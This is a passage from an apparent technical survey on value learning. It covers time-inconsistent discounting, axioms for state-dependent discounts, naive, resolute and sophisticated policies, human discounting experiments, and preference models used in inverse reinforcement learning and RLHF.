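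An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 values the options as follows:

| Steps it waits | Reward | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0.608 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 0.583 |

The agent plans to wait two steps. After one step, the values of the remaining options have all risen by a factor of 1/0.9, to 0.667, 0.675 and 0.648. Waiting one more step is still best, so the agent does so and collects 3/4.

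Not every inconsistent agent does badly here. With k = 0.2 per step, a hyperbolic agent plans to wait one step and then does so. Consistency is defined over all environments, and an inconsistent agent may never meet one where its inconsistency affects what it does. Game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead, so they have a constant horizon, but Lattimore and Hutter note that this seems to cause serious problems only rarely in practice, presumably because few games reward endless postponement. An agent that knows its preferences will change can also plan around the change, but it must predict its own future choices to do so.

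### Discounting that is almost consistent

Rounding errors alone will make a real agent's weights slightly inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter prove that slight inconsistency does limited damage. They measure the agent's *regret*, which is the value of its original best plan minus the value of what it actually does, both calculated with the weights it had at the start. They define the distance between the vectors at steps j and k as the sum of the absolute differences between their weights, over all dates from the later of the two steps onwards. With rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is at most

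ε + distance(1,T) + distance(1,2) + distance(2,3) + … + distance(T−1,T)

where T is the first step at which the original plan has an expected value of no more than ε left to collect.

Suppose successive vectors are never more than 0.001 apart, and that after 50 steps only 0.01 of the plan's value remains. The 49 distances between successive vectors then add up to at most 0.049, so the first and last vectors are also at most 0.049 apart. The regret is therefore at most 0.01 + 0.049 + 0.049 = 0.108, about a tenth of one full reward received immediately. Lattimore and Hutter construct cases where the regret nearly reaches the bound, so small inconsistencies at each step can add up over a long period.

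To get a useful bound on regret, the designer should first remove differences between discount vectors that come only from rescaling. An agent that applies γ = 0.9 from the present moment is consistent, but its raw vectors at successive steps are a distance of 1 apart. If discounting is measured from a fixed date instead, the vectors are identical and the bound is zero.

The theorem also shows that an exponential agent loses little by ignoring everything beyond a certain depth, as long as the weights it ignores are small. In the example of the growing reward, two steps are enough if the second has a weight of 0.9 instead of 1. The agent first compares 0.5 for collecting with 0.6 for waiting, so it waits. It waits again at 0.667 against 0.675, then collects at 0.75 against 0.72.

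Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, prove a similar result about preferences instead of plans. They consider choices between single payments at different dates. Under *stationarity*, an assumption that goes back to Tjalling Koopmans (1960), delaying both payments equally does not affect which one a person prefers. Exponential discounting follows. To measure how far someone departs from stationarity, one can calculate

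d(s + t) / (d(s) d(t))

for two delays s and t. For an exponential discounter this is always 1. Chambers and Echenique show that if it always stays between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε, there is some γ for which every weight d(t) differs from γ^t by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0.05, the weights are within about 5% of exponential ones at every delay, however long.

Hyperbolic discounting does not qualify. With k = 0.2, the measure is 1.17 for delays of 30 days and one day and 3.8 for two delays of 30 days, and it grows without limit as both delays get longer. An observer who treats a hyperbolic discounter as approximately exponential may do well over a few days, but no value of γ will fit over long periods.

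### Discounts that depend on the state and action

Lattimore and Hutter assume that the agent adds up weighted rewards. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, starts instead from preferences and works out what form a rational agent's utility must have. His agent compares *prospects*, each of which consists of a starting state s and a policy Π to follow from there. It can also compare lotteries over prospects. He proposes seven axioms:

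1. *Asymmetry.* If the agent prefers p to q, it does not also prefer q to p.
2. *Negative transitivity.* If it does not prefer p to q, and does not prefer q to r, then it does not prefer p to r.
3. *Independence.* If it prefers p to q, it also prefers a lottery between p and r to a lottery with the same odds between q and r.
4. *Continuity.* If it prefers p to q and q to r, then some lottery between p and r is better than q and another is worse.
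5. *Irrelevance of unrealizable actions.* Two policies that lead to the same behaviour from a state are equally good there, even if they differ in situations that could never arise.
6. *Dynamic consistency.* Once the agent has settled on its present action, its ranking of plans for the next step onwards matches the ranking it will have after taking that action.
7. *Horizon continuity.* If the agent follows Π for n steps and then switches to any other policy, the result becomes as good as following Π for ever as n grows.

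The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms of expected utility, with which they showed in the 1940s that a rational agent maximises the average of some utility function. From these and the next two, Pitis derives the equation

U(s, aΠ) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) E[U(s′, Π)]

where aΠ means taking action a and then following Π, and E is the average over the possible next states s′. The equation resembles the one for an ordinary Markov decision process, except that the constant γ has become a function Γ(s,a) of the state and the action.

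The proof starts from a fixed state and action. By dynamic consistency, utility before the action and expected utility after it rank all later plans in the same order. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that two utility functions with the same preferences over lotteries can differ only by a positive multiple and an added constant. Here the multiple is Γ(s,a) and the constant is R(s,a).

This does not contradict Strotz, who assumed that only delay matters. Weights that depend on the calendar date are a special case of Pitis's equation if the state includes the date. The discount at date t is then w(t + 1)/w(t). For the person in the example who measures all delays from one fixed day, the discount is 0.833 at the start and 0.972 a month later.

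Pitis uses the example of a walker on a cliff with three parallel paths to show that a constant discount can be too restrictive. The walker can move down one level at a time but can never climb back up. Staying on the low path forever is worth 100, staying on the middle path is worth 0, and staying on the high path is worth 50. From the middle path, moving down immediately is worth 80, and waiting one time step first is worth 70. From the high path, going straight down to the low path is worth 70, and waiting one time step first is worth 60.

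No constant discount fits these values, although they look reasonable. With γ = 0.9, a step along the middle path must have a reward of 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, and a step along the high path a reward of 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. Staying on the middle path for ever would then be worth −20 and staying on the high path −30, which is the wrong order. For every γ below 1, the middle path's reward is higher by 10 − 10γ, so the order is always wrong. The values do fit if the discount is 0.5 for a step along the high path, 0.875 for a step along the middle path and 0.9 for all other moves.

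### Discounts greater than 1

Pitis's axioms even allow Γ(s,a) to exceed 1, so that an action makes the future count for more. Suppose the walker slips from the high path to the middle one half of the time, and a step along the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount of 1.2. A walker who tries to stay up, and heads for the low path after a slip, has a utility of

U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80)

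which gives U = 182.5. This is finite because the chance of still being on the high path halves at each step, while the weight grows by only a fifth. If the walker never slipped, the total would be infinite, but that has a probability of zero.

Richard Meyer (1976) and Larry Epstein (1983) had derived a similar equation in which the discount cannot exceed 1. They assumed that every conceivable sequence of events has a bounded utility. Pitis objects that an agent need not evaluate impossible sequences, such as a chess game in which White plays the same pawn move for ever. His objection is weaker in the cliff example, because the walker could stay up for any finite number of steps and the utility of such runs has no upper limit. A designer who considers unbounded utility unacceptable has a reason to keep the limit of 1.

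Large discounts also cause problems for the softmax rule. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives an example in which a safe action has a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.5, while a risky one has a reward of −25 and a discount of 2. Always choosing the safe action is best and is worth 20. But a softmax chooser sometimes takes the risky action, which doubles the weight of everything that follows. If the model includes a bonus for keeping choices varied, there is no finite value when β is below about 0.38. Horizon continuity excludes this example, because an agent that always chose the risky action would care more and more about the distant future.

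### What the axioms assume

The theorem assumes dynamic consistency, so it describes consistent agents but doesn't show that anyone ought to be one. The hyperbolic discounter in the dollar example violates the sixth axiom. Many people also violate the third, independence. Chambers and Echenique discuss an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which 82% of respondents preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 83% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Both chances of winning in the second choice are a quarter of those in the first, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain 3,000 to also prefer the 25% chance of 3,000. The violation may be small. According to a model fitted to such choices, raising the 25% chance to 27% would remove the conflict.

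Pitis also assumes that preferences between prospects do not depend on the past. Ana's declining enjoyment of late films breaks this assumption unless the state records her recent evenings. Pitis shows that a designer can always add enough history to the state, but this may make the number of states infinite. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) takes a related approach, in which preferences depend on a variable that is updated at each step, and the consistency axiom uses the updated value.

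The assumption furthest from behaviour is that the agent can compare prospects with different starting states. People don't get to choose, for example, whether to start out rested or tired. Pitis appeals to a choice from behind a "veil of ignorance", where the agent does not yet know which state it will be in, but admits that people have no obvious way to express such preferences. R and Γ therefore depend on comparisons between starting states that a value learner will never see anyone make.

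A constant discount factor may be enough if the person always acts perfectly. Pitis proves that for any constant γ that is at least 0 and less than 1, exactly one reward function reproduces the true utilities of acting optimally, in every state and after every first action. In the cliff example, γ = 0.9 correctly makes the walker head straight for the low path. It misranks only inferior plans, such as staying on the high path or the middle one. An agent that cannot find the best plan has to choose among inferior ones, and this misranking could lead it to choose badly.

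### When preferences reduce to discounted reward

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward the *reward hypothesis*, according to which maximising expected cumulative reward can capture everything people mean by goals. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They consider preferences over lotteries of finite histories, and add one axiom to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. Suppose the same event e, consisting of one observation and one action, happens before either of two histories. The axiom requires the strength of the preference between the histories to shrink by a factor γ(e) between 0 and 1, which depends on the event but not on the histories. The five axioms hold exactly when there is a reward function r such that

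u(e followed by h) = r(e) + γ(e) u(h)

for every history h. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

Related axioms give other kinds of discounting. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), by Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh, uses an additivity axiom under which rewards add up with no discount. Their weaker "memoryless" axiom requires only that a shared first event never reverses a preference. Bowling and colleagues prove that this axiom is equivalent to theirs without the upper limit of 1 on γ(e). *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) requires the discount factor to be the same throughout.

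Some sensible goals fail these tests. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 on a coin toss, then chooses a further 0 or 1, and wants a high total and low variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the coin's result gives exactly 1 every time. If the agent's objective subtracts more than 2 from the average for each unit of variance, the second policy is better, but it depends on the earlier result, so the shared-event axiom fails. The designer can fix this by including the earlier result in the state. Goals with a constraint, such as making a taxi as fast as possible while keeping its average risk below some level, can violate independence or continuity.

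The theorem also depends on how preferences between policies relate to preferences between histories. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if its lottery over histories is at least as good at every history length beyond some point. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) identifies this link as a separate assumption and calls for fuller study of the alternatives.

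### Combining different discount rates

Even consistent preferences can become inconsistent when an agent adds them together. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone who can either work or play each day. Play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, while work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. The person values a plan by adding the two discounted totals:

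| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Tomorrow the same calculation gives the same answer, so the person plays every day and ends up following the worst of the four plans. A value learner runs the same risk if it serves two people with different discount factors, or if it is unsure of one person's discount factor and averages over the possibilities afresh each day.

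Pitis proves that this problem is general. If the combined preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, and are indifferent whenever every component is, they must be a weighted sum of the components. If the weights are also fixed, all the discount factors must be equal. The solution is to let the weights depend on the past, multiplying each one by its component's discount factor at every step. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Playing once more before working is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while working at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the person works.

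Under this solution, the first day's preferences determine everything that happens afterwards, which Pitis regards as a strong case against relying on consistency over long periods. After 30 days, play has about one 45-millionth of its original weight relative to work, even if the person enjoys it as much as ever. Pitis suggests gradually replacing the old weights with current ones, which gives up some consistency so that later preferences also count.

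## Modelling how a person's utility and discounting produce choices

To infer a person's utility function from her choices, a value learner needs a *behavioural model*, a rule that turns a reward function and a discount function into choices. The usual rule is softmax, which relies on the Q-function and so assumes that the person will act optimally after the present action. This assumption is clear for an exponential discounter, because she will judge her later actions as she judges them now. A hyperbolic discounter may reverse her plans, so "optimally" has at least three meanings for her.

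### One gym membership, three policies

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) uses the example of a person who is thinking of joining a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1. At the next step she can exercise, which has a reward of −16, and one step later she enjoys the benefit, which has a reward of 30. She can instead go home, either at once or after buying the membership, for a reward of 0. Her discount function is d(t) = 1/(1 + t).

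| Course of action | Value at the start | Value after buying |
|---|---|---|
| Go home at once | 0 | – |
| Buy, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| Buy, exercise, enjoy the benefit | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 |

At the start, her best plan is to buy and exercise. Once she has bought, the weight on the effort doubles from 1/2 to 1, while the weight on the benefit rises only from 1/3 to 1/2, so she now prefers to go home.

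With a *resolute* policy, she keeps to the plan that was best at the start, so she buys the membership and exercises. With a *naïve* policy, she makes a new plan at every step and takes its first action, without allowing for later changes of mind. She buys the membership but then goes home, which is the worst of the three outcomes as she valued them at the start. With a *sophisticated* policy, she chooses the best action given what she will actually do later. She foresees that she would not exercise, so she never buys the membership.

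Let V(s,n,π) be the expected total reward from state s onwards under policy π, with the present reward weighted by d(n), the next by d(n + 1), and so on.

- A policy is resolute if, after any n steps, no other policy has a higher V(s,n,π).
- A policy is naïve if each of its actions is the first step of some policy with the highest V(s,0,π).
- A policy is sophisticated if each of its actions has the highest value, with discounting measured from the present, given that the same policy chooses all later actions.

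Under exponential discounting, V(s,n,π) is γ^n times V(s,0,π), so the plan that was best at the start is still best at every later step. A person who replans will choose the same plan again, and a person who correctly predicts her own behaviour will expect to follow it. Skalse and Abate prove that in this case a policy is resolute, naïve or sophisticated exactly when it is optimal in the ordinary sense.

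### Adding noise

Each policy has a softmax version, P(a) ∝ exp(βQ), with its own Q-function:

Resolute: Q(s,n,a) = d(n) r(s,a) + the expected value of the highest V(s′,n + 1,π)

Naïve: Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + the expected value of the highest V(s′,1,π)

Sophisticated: Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + the expected value of V(s′,1,π), where π is the sophisticated policy itself

(The printed formula for the resolute case omits the weight d(n) on the present reward. Without it, the resolute person would go home after buying.) At β = 1, the three models give these probabilities in the gym example:

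| Policy | Buys and exercises | Buys and goes home | Never buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax resolute | 64% | 9% | 27% |
| Softmax naïve | 20% | 53% | 27% |
| Softmax sophisticated | 7% | 20% | 73% |

The resolute and naïve models differ only in what she does after buying a membership. The naïve and sophisticated models differ only in how often she buys one, so an observer who watched only existing members could not tell those two models apart.

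In Skalse and Abate's sophisticated model, the person chooses noisily but expects her later self to make no mistakes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, model people who allow for their own noise. They calculate the expected utility of an action at delay t as

EU(s,t,a) = U(s,a)/(1 + kt) + the average of EU(s′,t + 1,a′)

where the average is over next states s′ and next actions a′. A naïve person predicts a′ as if she would still discount from today's standpoint, with the delay set to t + 1. A sophisticated person sets the delay to 0, which is what she will really do when the time comes. In the gym example, with k = 1 and the same amount of noise, the sophisticated person buys on 39% of occasions instead of 27%, because she knows there is some chance that she will exercise after all. The naïve person buys on 68% instead of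 73%, because she allows for a lapse.

In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice wants to go to a vegetarian café and takes the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop. When she gets close to the shop, she goes in. Beth has similar preferences but takes a longer route that avoids the shop. On the naïve model, Alice's detour is evidence that she values the café more highly, since otherwise she would not have set out for it. An observer who assumed consistent preferences would have to call her route a mistake.

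To test whether people reason this way, Evans and colleagues showed the two routes to 120 people who had already seen the same walker go to the café twice. Participants rated possible explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's, above wanting variety or a long walk. This supports the models as accounts of how people interpret one another, but it doesn't show how often people are actually naïve or sophisticated. Skalse and Abate leave open which model fits human behaviour best.

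### Time-dependent plans and ties

A resolute policy may have to depend on the time as well as the state. Suppose a person can take a reward of 2 now or 3 one step later, again with d(t) = 1/(1 + t). If she faces this choice at the start, she compares 2 with 3/2 and takes the 2. If she reaches it after two steps, she still measures delay from the start, so she compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits for the 3. An observer can't predict her choice without knowing when her plan began. A naïve or sophisticated person takes the 2 in both cases.

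A different complication with sophisticated policies is that there may be several with different values. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, a person can take 1/2 now or continue to a choice between 1 immediately and 2 a step later. When she reaches that choice, both options are worth 1 to her, so either is consistent with sophistication. Viewed from the start, however, they are worth 1/2 and 2/3. If she expects to wait for the 2, continuing is better than stopping. If she expects to take the 1, continuing and stopping are both worth 1/2, so stopping is also sophisticated.

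Mixing the two policies doesn't work either. If she tossed a coin at both points, continuing would be worth 7/12, and she would never have a reason to stop. Skalse and Abate break such ties by assuming that the person chooses among equally good actions with equal probability. This convention, which the person's preferences don't require, gives a unique Q-function whenever every course of events ends within a fixed number of steps.

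Without a limit on the number of steps, a sophisticated person may have to randomise. Suppose she can either take a small reward of 1 and return to the same choice two steps later, or set off for a reward of 100 that is 29 steps away. Each time she takes the small reward, there is a 1% chance that the opportunity ends. Setting off now is worth 100/30 = 3.33. If she expects always to take the small reward, doing so is worth about 3.01, so she should set off. If she expects to set off next time, taking one small reward first is worth about 4.1, so she should delay. A sophisticated person therefore cannot follow a rule of taking the same action at every visit, but she can follow a rule of setting off with a particular probability.

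### A game against later selves

Lattimore and Hutter treat sophistication as a game with one player for each time step. Each player chooses only the action at her own step but cares about the whole sequence of rewards, weighted by her own discount vector. In their example, the first player gives weights of 2, 1 and 2 to the rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3. The second player gives weights of 3 and 1 to those at steps 2 and 3.

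| Rewards at steps 1, 2, 3 | Value to the first player | Value to the second player |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The first player can secure the first sequence or let the second player choose between the other two. She would like 1, 1, 3, but the second player would choose 1, 3, 0, so she takes the 4. Reasoning from the last decision back to the first in this way is called *backward induction*. It leads to a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, a policy from which no player could gain by changing only her own action, whatever has happened so far. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a policy exists even with infinitely many steps, provided the expected value of the remaining rewards shrinks to zero.

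The equilibrium may not be unique. Lattimore and Hutter's agent with a two-step horizon could collect a reward of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, depending on how long it waited, and it never collected when it replanned naïvely. If the agent at each step is treated as a separate player, the game has exactly two equilibria. Each player prefers to wait for the larger reward if the next player will collect it, and otherwise collects, because no other reward falls within her horizon. The players who would collect are therefore either all those at odd steps or all those at even steps, and the agent gets 1/2 or 2/3. The first player would prefer 2/3 and can start by waiting, but Lattimore and Hutter consider the general problem of choosing between equilibria a further reason to avoid inconsistent discounting.

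Lattimore and Hutter prove that sometimes no discount function exists under which the sophisticated person is simply maximising. Suppose the reward of 3 in the second sequence of the table falls to 1. The second player would now choose 1, 1, 3, so the first player leaves the choice to her and gets a value of 9. The first player has changed her action because an option she had rejected became worse. A person who maximises any fixed weighted total would not do this, except to break a tie. A learner that leaves out the person's foresight therefore cannot always make up for it by adjusting the discount function it attributes to her.

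### How people treat delay in experiments

To measure discounting, researchers usually ask people to choose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later, then vary one of the amounts. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice*, a study of older adults, estimated the immediate or earlier sum that each participant found as good as 20 euros paid later. Repeating this for several delays traces a discount function. According to *Don't Let Me Do That!*, a review of models of precommitment, a person's discount function is generally stable over time.

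People's discount functions are rarely exponential. According to *Discounting Behavior in Problem Gambling*, Richard Thaler reported in 1981 that people discount a reward at a higher annual rate when it is one year away than when it is three years away. Preference reversals are more direct evidence. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked people to choose a healthy or an unhealthy snack for the following week, then let them choose again when the snack was available immediately. They picked the healthy snack more often in advance. The review *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* describes this experiment and lists several later studies that challenge the hyperbolic explanation of reversals.

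*Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* points out that an exponential formula can produce a reversal if the two rewards have different rates. For instance, if a person discounts $100 at 11% a day and $110 at 10% a day, compounded continuously, she prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow (100 against 99.5). If both rewards are 30 days further away, she prefers the $110 (5.0 against 3.7). The formula can't produce this reversal with a single rate for both rewards.

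Economists often use a *quasi-hyperbolic* function instead. It gives an immediate reward a weight of 1 and every later one a weight of

d(t) = b δ^t

where b is between 0 and 1. (They usually write β for b, which here would clash with the softmax rule.) With b = 0.7 and δ = 0.99 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth $76 today, so the person takes $100 now. When both payments are in the future, b reduces them equally and she prefers the $110. All her inconsistency comes from the special weight on the present, whereas a hyperbolic discounter's patience keeps growing with delay.

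*Incidental rewarding cues influence economic decisions in people with obesity* compared how well all three functions fit the choices of people with and without obesity, using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The mean was 130.1 for the exponential function, 111.5 for the hyperbolic and 106.5 for the quasi-hyperbolic. The exponential function clearly did worst, but the other two were much closer to each other, and one experiment is little reason to prefer either of them for every person and every type of reward.

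People also differ greatly in how they discount the future. *It will be worth it, in the end* (Newall and Peacey, 2026) describes research in which people completed a story about a man who wakes up and begins to think about his future. Heroin addicts' stories extended nine days into the future on average, compared with 4.7 years for a matched group. Mei Wang and colleagues surveyed students in 45 countries and found large differences in discounting, which had little or no correlation with income, inflation or interest rates. *Cultural Differences in Investing in Others and in the Future* notes that the participants outside the West were all students of economics or business, so they may not represent their countries well. *Universal time preference* combined many studies into one index of patience per country. Across 76 countries, the index had a correlation of 0.89 with patience scores from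 a separate global survey, so the national differences are probably not an artefact of one questionnaire. A learner that gave everybody the same discount function would therefore be wrong about many people.

### Preference, error or effort

All these fits treat the discount function as part of what people want. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested whether the hyperbolic pattern comes instead from the difficulty of the calculation. They gave 500 people ordinary choices between earlier and later payments, along with "atemporal mirrors" of the same choices. In a mirror, a person might value $50 "shrunk" 12 times by 4%, and receive the money immediately. The right answer is 50 × 0.96¹² = $30.64. Nobody has to wait, so impatience cannot affect the answer, and any departure from the exponential formula loses money.

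The hyperbolic pattern was about as strong in the mirrors. People undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and greatly overvalued those that had shrunk many times. When Enke and colleagues fitted the quasi-hyperbolic function to these answers, they got b = 0.85. Economists would normally take that as strong evidence of a special attachment to the present, but in the mirrors it could only reflect mistakes.

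They also found that people who made larger errors in the mirrors tended to behave similarly when the delays were real (correlation 0.34). Among 645 other participants, those who were confident in their choices discounted almost exponentially, while those who doubted them were much more hyperbolic. The pattern was stronger when amounts or dates were written as algebraic expressions for a further group of 302. Enke and Graeber (2021) had earlier found that people who were nervous about making a mistake were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient.

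The mirrors show that difficulty alone can produce a hyperbolic pattern, but they don't rule out other causes. A correlation of 0.34 leaves most of the variation between people unexplained, although measurement noise would lower the correlation. Difficulty is also a hard way to explain the snack experiment, because choosing between fruit and chocolate takes no arithmetic. For money, Enke and colleagues recommend asking people to choose between two payments, then delaying both by the same amount and asking again. They found that task complexity distorted estimates of present bias from the shape of the discount curve, but not estimates from this design.

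In Newall and Peacey's theory, people discount consistently but only consider events as far ahead as they have the attention to imagine. In the gym example, someone who looks one step ahead sees the cost of the membership and the effort of exercising, but not the benefit, and so stays at home. Someone who looks one step further also sees the benefit of 30. To explain reversals, Newall and Peacey also assume that imagining a month next year takes less attention than imagining the coming month. A person can then see the full consequences of a diet that starts next year, but not of one that starts today. The theory predicts that prompting people to think further ahead will help them act on their long-term goals. Newall and Peacey cite earlier interventions that seem to have worked in this way, but present no new data.

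Delay also brings uncertainty, and *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* describes a long debate over whether people discount the delay itself or the risk that comes with it. A known, constant risk gives exponential weights, but an unknown risk does not. Suppose a person thinks the chance of losing a promised reward is equally likely to be 50% or 1% per step. The weight of the reward falls by about a quarter over the first step but by only about 1% per step after ten steps, because a reward that has survived that long is probably safe. Her discount function looks roughly hyperbolic, yet she need not reverse her plans. If the reward is still there after ten steps, she has learned that the risk is low, and she remains as patient as she expected to be.

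A learner that is unsure which explanation is right can look for situations where the explanations predict different choices. If a person wants immediate rewards for their own sake, a clearer description of the options should have little effect on her choices. If she is miscalculating, it should make them more consistent. Reliable information about the risk should affect her choices most if she is worried that the later reward will never come.

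### Judging short clips of behaviour

People can also teach a value learner by comparing two short clips of behaviour, such as a robot moving across a room, and saying which they prefer. The learner gives each clip a score and assumes the softmax rule for two options:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Most systems use the *partial return* model, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017. It assumes that a person judges a clip by the sum of the rewards within it and ignores everything that happens after it ends.

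Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people don't judge this way. Suppose a robot is four steps from its goal and each step has a reward of −1. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and the other shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts an even split, but most people would surely prefer the first.

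Knox and colleagues score clips by *regret*, the sum of V(s) − Q(s,a) over the actions shown. Each term is the expected return lost by taking that action instead of the best available one. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, because the robot is six steps from the goal after taking two. The softmax rule then gives the first clip a 98% probability of being preferred. Regret depends on decisions and not luck, so a judge who uses it would mark down a clip of someone buying a lottery ticket even if the ticket won. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by decisions or by outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

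To test the two models, they taught people to drive a delivery van around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination added 50 to the score, hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and each road square subtracted 1 or 2 before small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After removing participants who had not understood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The prediction error (cross-entropy loss) was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. This means the regret model assigned a typical probability of 57% to the choices people made, against 54% for partial return. The improvement is modest, and much of what people chose remained unexplained. With large training sets, both models led to near-optimal driving, though regret needed fewer comparisons to do so reliably.

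*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that partial return remains attractive because it is simpler to use, and that the main method of training language models on human preferences can be derived from either the partial-return or the regret model. The choice of model still affects how the learned function is interpreted. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the learner assumes partial return. Both models sum one number per step, so the learner mistakes each action's *advantage*, Q(s,a) − V(s), for its reward.

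In the example of Ana's evenings, a late night has an advantage of −0.6 because it leaves her tired the next day. A learner that made this mistake would record late nights as slightly unpleasant in themselves. Its advice would still be good in ordinary weeks, but if Ana went on holiday and could sleep in, a late night would no longer leave her tired. The learner would still advise her to go to bed early, although she would now gain 3 by watching the film.

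Regret also assumes that the judge knows which actions are best. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a judge who wrongly believes that a robot leaving a grid on the left will reappear on the right, next to some treasure. She prefers clips in which it moves left. A learner that knows the grid does not wrap around, and assumes that she knows it too, would infer that she finds something valuable on the left. Marklund and Van Roy propose the *bootstrapped return*, which adds the judge's own estimate of the future to the rewards shown:

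score = Σ r(s,a) + V(final state)

The learner fits the reward r and V together, so V can account for a mistaken belief about the grid without changing r. If the judge considers only the rewards shown, the learner can set V to 0 everywhere, which turns the score into the partial return.

In a simulation, two judges with the same goal but different beliefs about a 5 × 5 grid compared three-step clips. The learner recovered their shared reward function from either judge's choices. However, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than Knox and colleagues collected from 50 people. Comparing clips that end in the same state speeds up learning, because V then cancels out.

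Neither approach fully settles what a judge with inconsistent preferences would do. Knox and colleagues' delivery task has no discounting, and Marklund and Van Roy's theorem concerns preferences in the limit as the discount factor approaches 1. If the judge discounts hyperbolically, the value of a clip's final state depends on what she expects to happen next. Suppose she compares a clip of someone buying a gym membership with one of the same person going straight home, using the rewards and discount function from the gym example. By partial return, the clips score −1 and 0. If she expects the buyer to exercise, the first clip is worth 1 and she prefers it. If she expects the buyer to give up, it is worth −1 and she prefers the second. A judge who prefers the second clip may therefore have ignored the future, or she may have correctly predicted that the buyer would give up.

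## Computing the inference from observed choices

Once the designer has chosen a behavioural model, the observer can infer a reward function by giving each candidate a prior probability, working out how a person with those rewards would plan, calculating how probable the observed choices would be under that plan, and updating the priors by Bayes' theorem. Planning takes the most computation, and most of the methods below reduce the amount of planning needed.

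### One update by hand

Suppose an observer knows that a film adds 3 to Ana's evening, that her discount factor is 0.9 and that she follows the softmax rule with β = 1. The observer doesn't know how much a rested day is worth to her, and considers 2, 4 and 6 equally likely. Ana then goes to bed early on seven evenings out of ten.

If a rested day is worth w, an early night is better than a late one by 0.9w − 3, whether Ana starts the evening rested or tired. The softmax rule turns this difference into a probability for each evening's choice, and multiplying the ten probabilities gives the *likelihood*.

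| Worth of a rested day | Gain from an early night | Chance of an early night | Likelihood of the ten choices | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.2 | 23% | 0.00002 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 65% | 0.00208 | 86% |
| 6 | 2.4 | 92% | 0.00031 | 13% |

In general, if θ stands for the unknown numbers in the reward function, the likelihood of T choices is

L(θ) = P(a₁|s₁,θ) × P(a₂|s₂,θ) × … × P(a_T|s_T,θ)

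The full likelihood also includes the probability of each change of state. If the observer knows those probabilities, they are the same for every candidate and cancel out.

The observer can look for the single value of θ with the highest likelihood instead of weighing candidates. For Ana this value is w = 4.27, at which she would go to bed early on exactly 70% of evenings.

### The nested loop

Rust's nested fixed point algorithm, which he used for the bus engines, finds this maximum with two loops. The outer loop moves θ in whichever direction raises the likelihood, and the inner loop solves the person's planning problem for each value of θ. The Q-function keeps its usual definition, but the value of a state becomes

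V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s,a)), summed over the actions a

This formula replaces the largest Q-value with a smoothed maximum. In the economists' model, the person has temporary reasons for choosing that the observer cannot see, so having several good options is worth more than having one. With β = 1, two options worth 10 each give V = 10.69, because the person can take whichever suits them better at the time. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir's Bayesian IRL (2007) kept the ordinary maximum, which in effect treats unexpected choices as mistakes.

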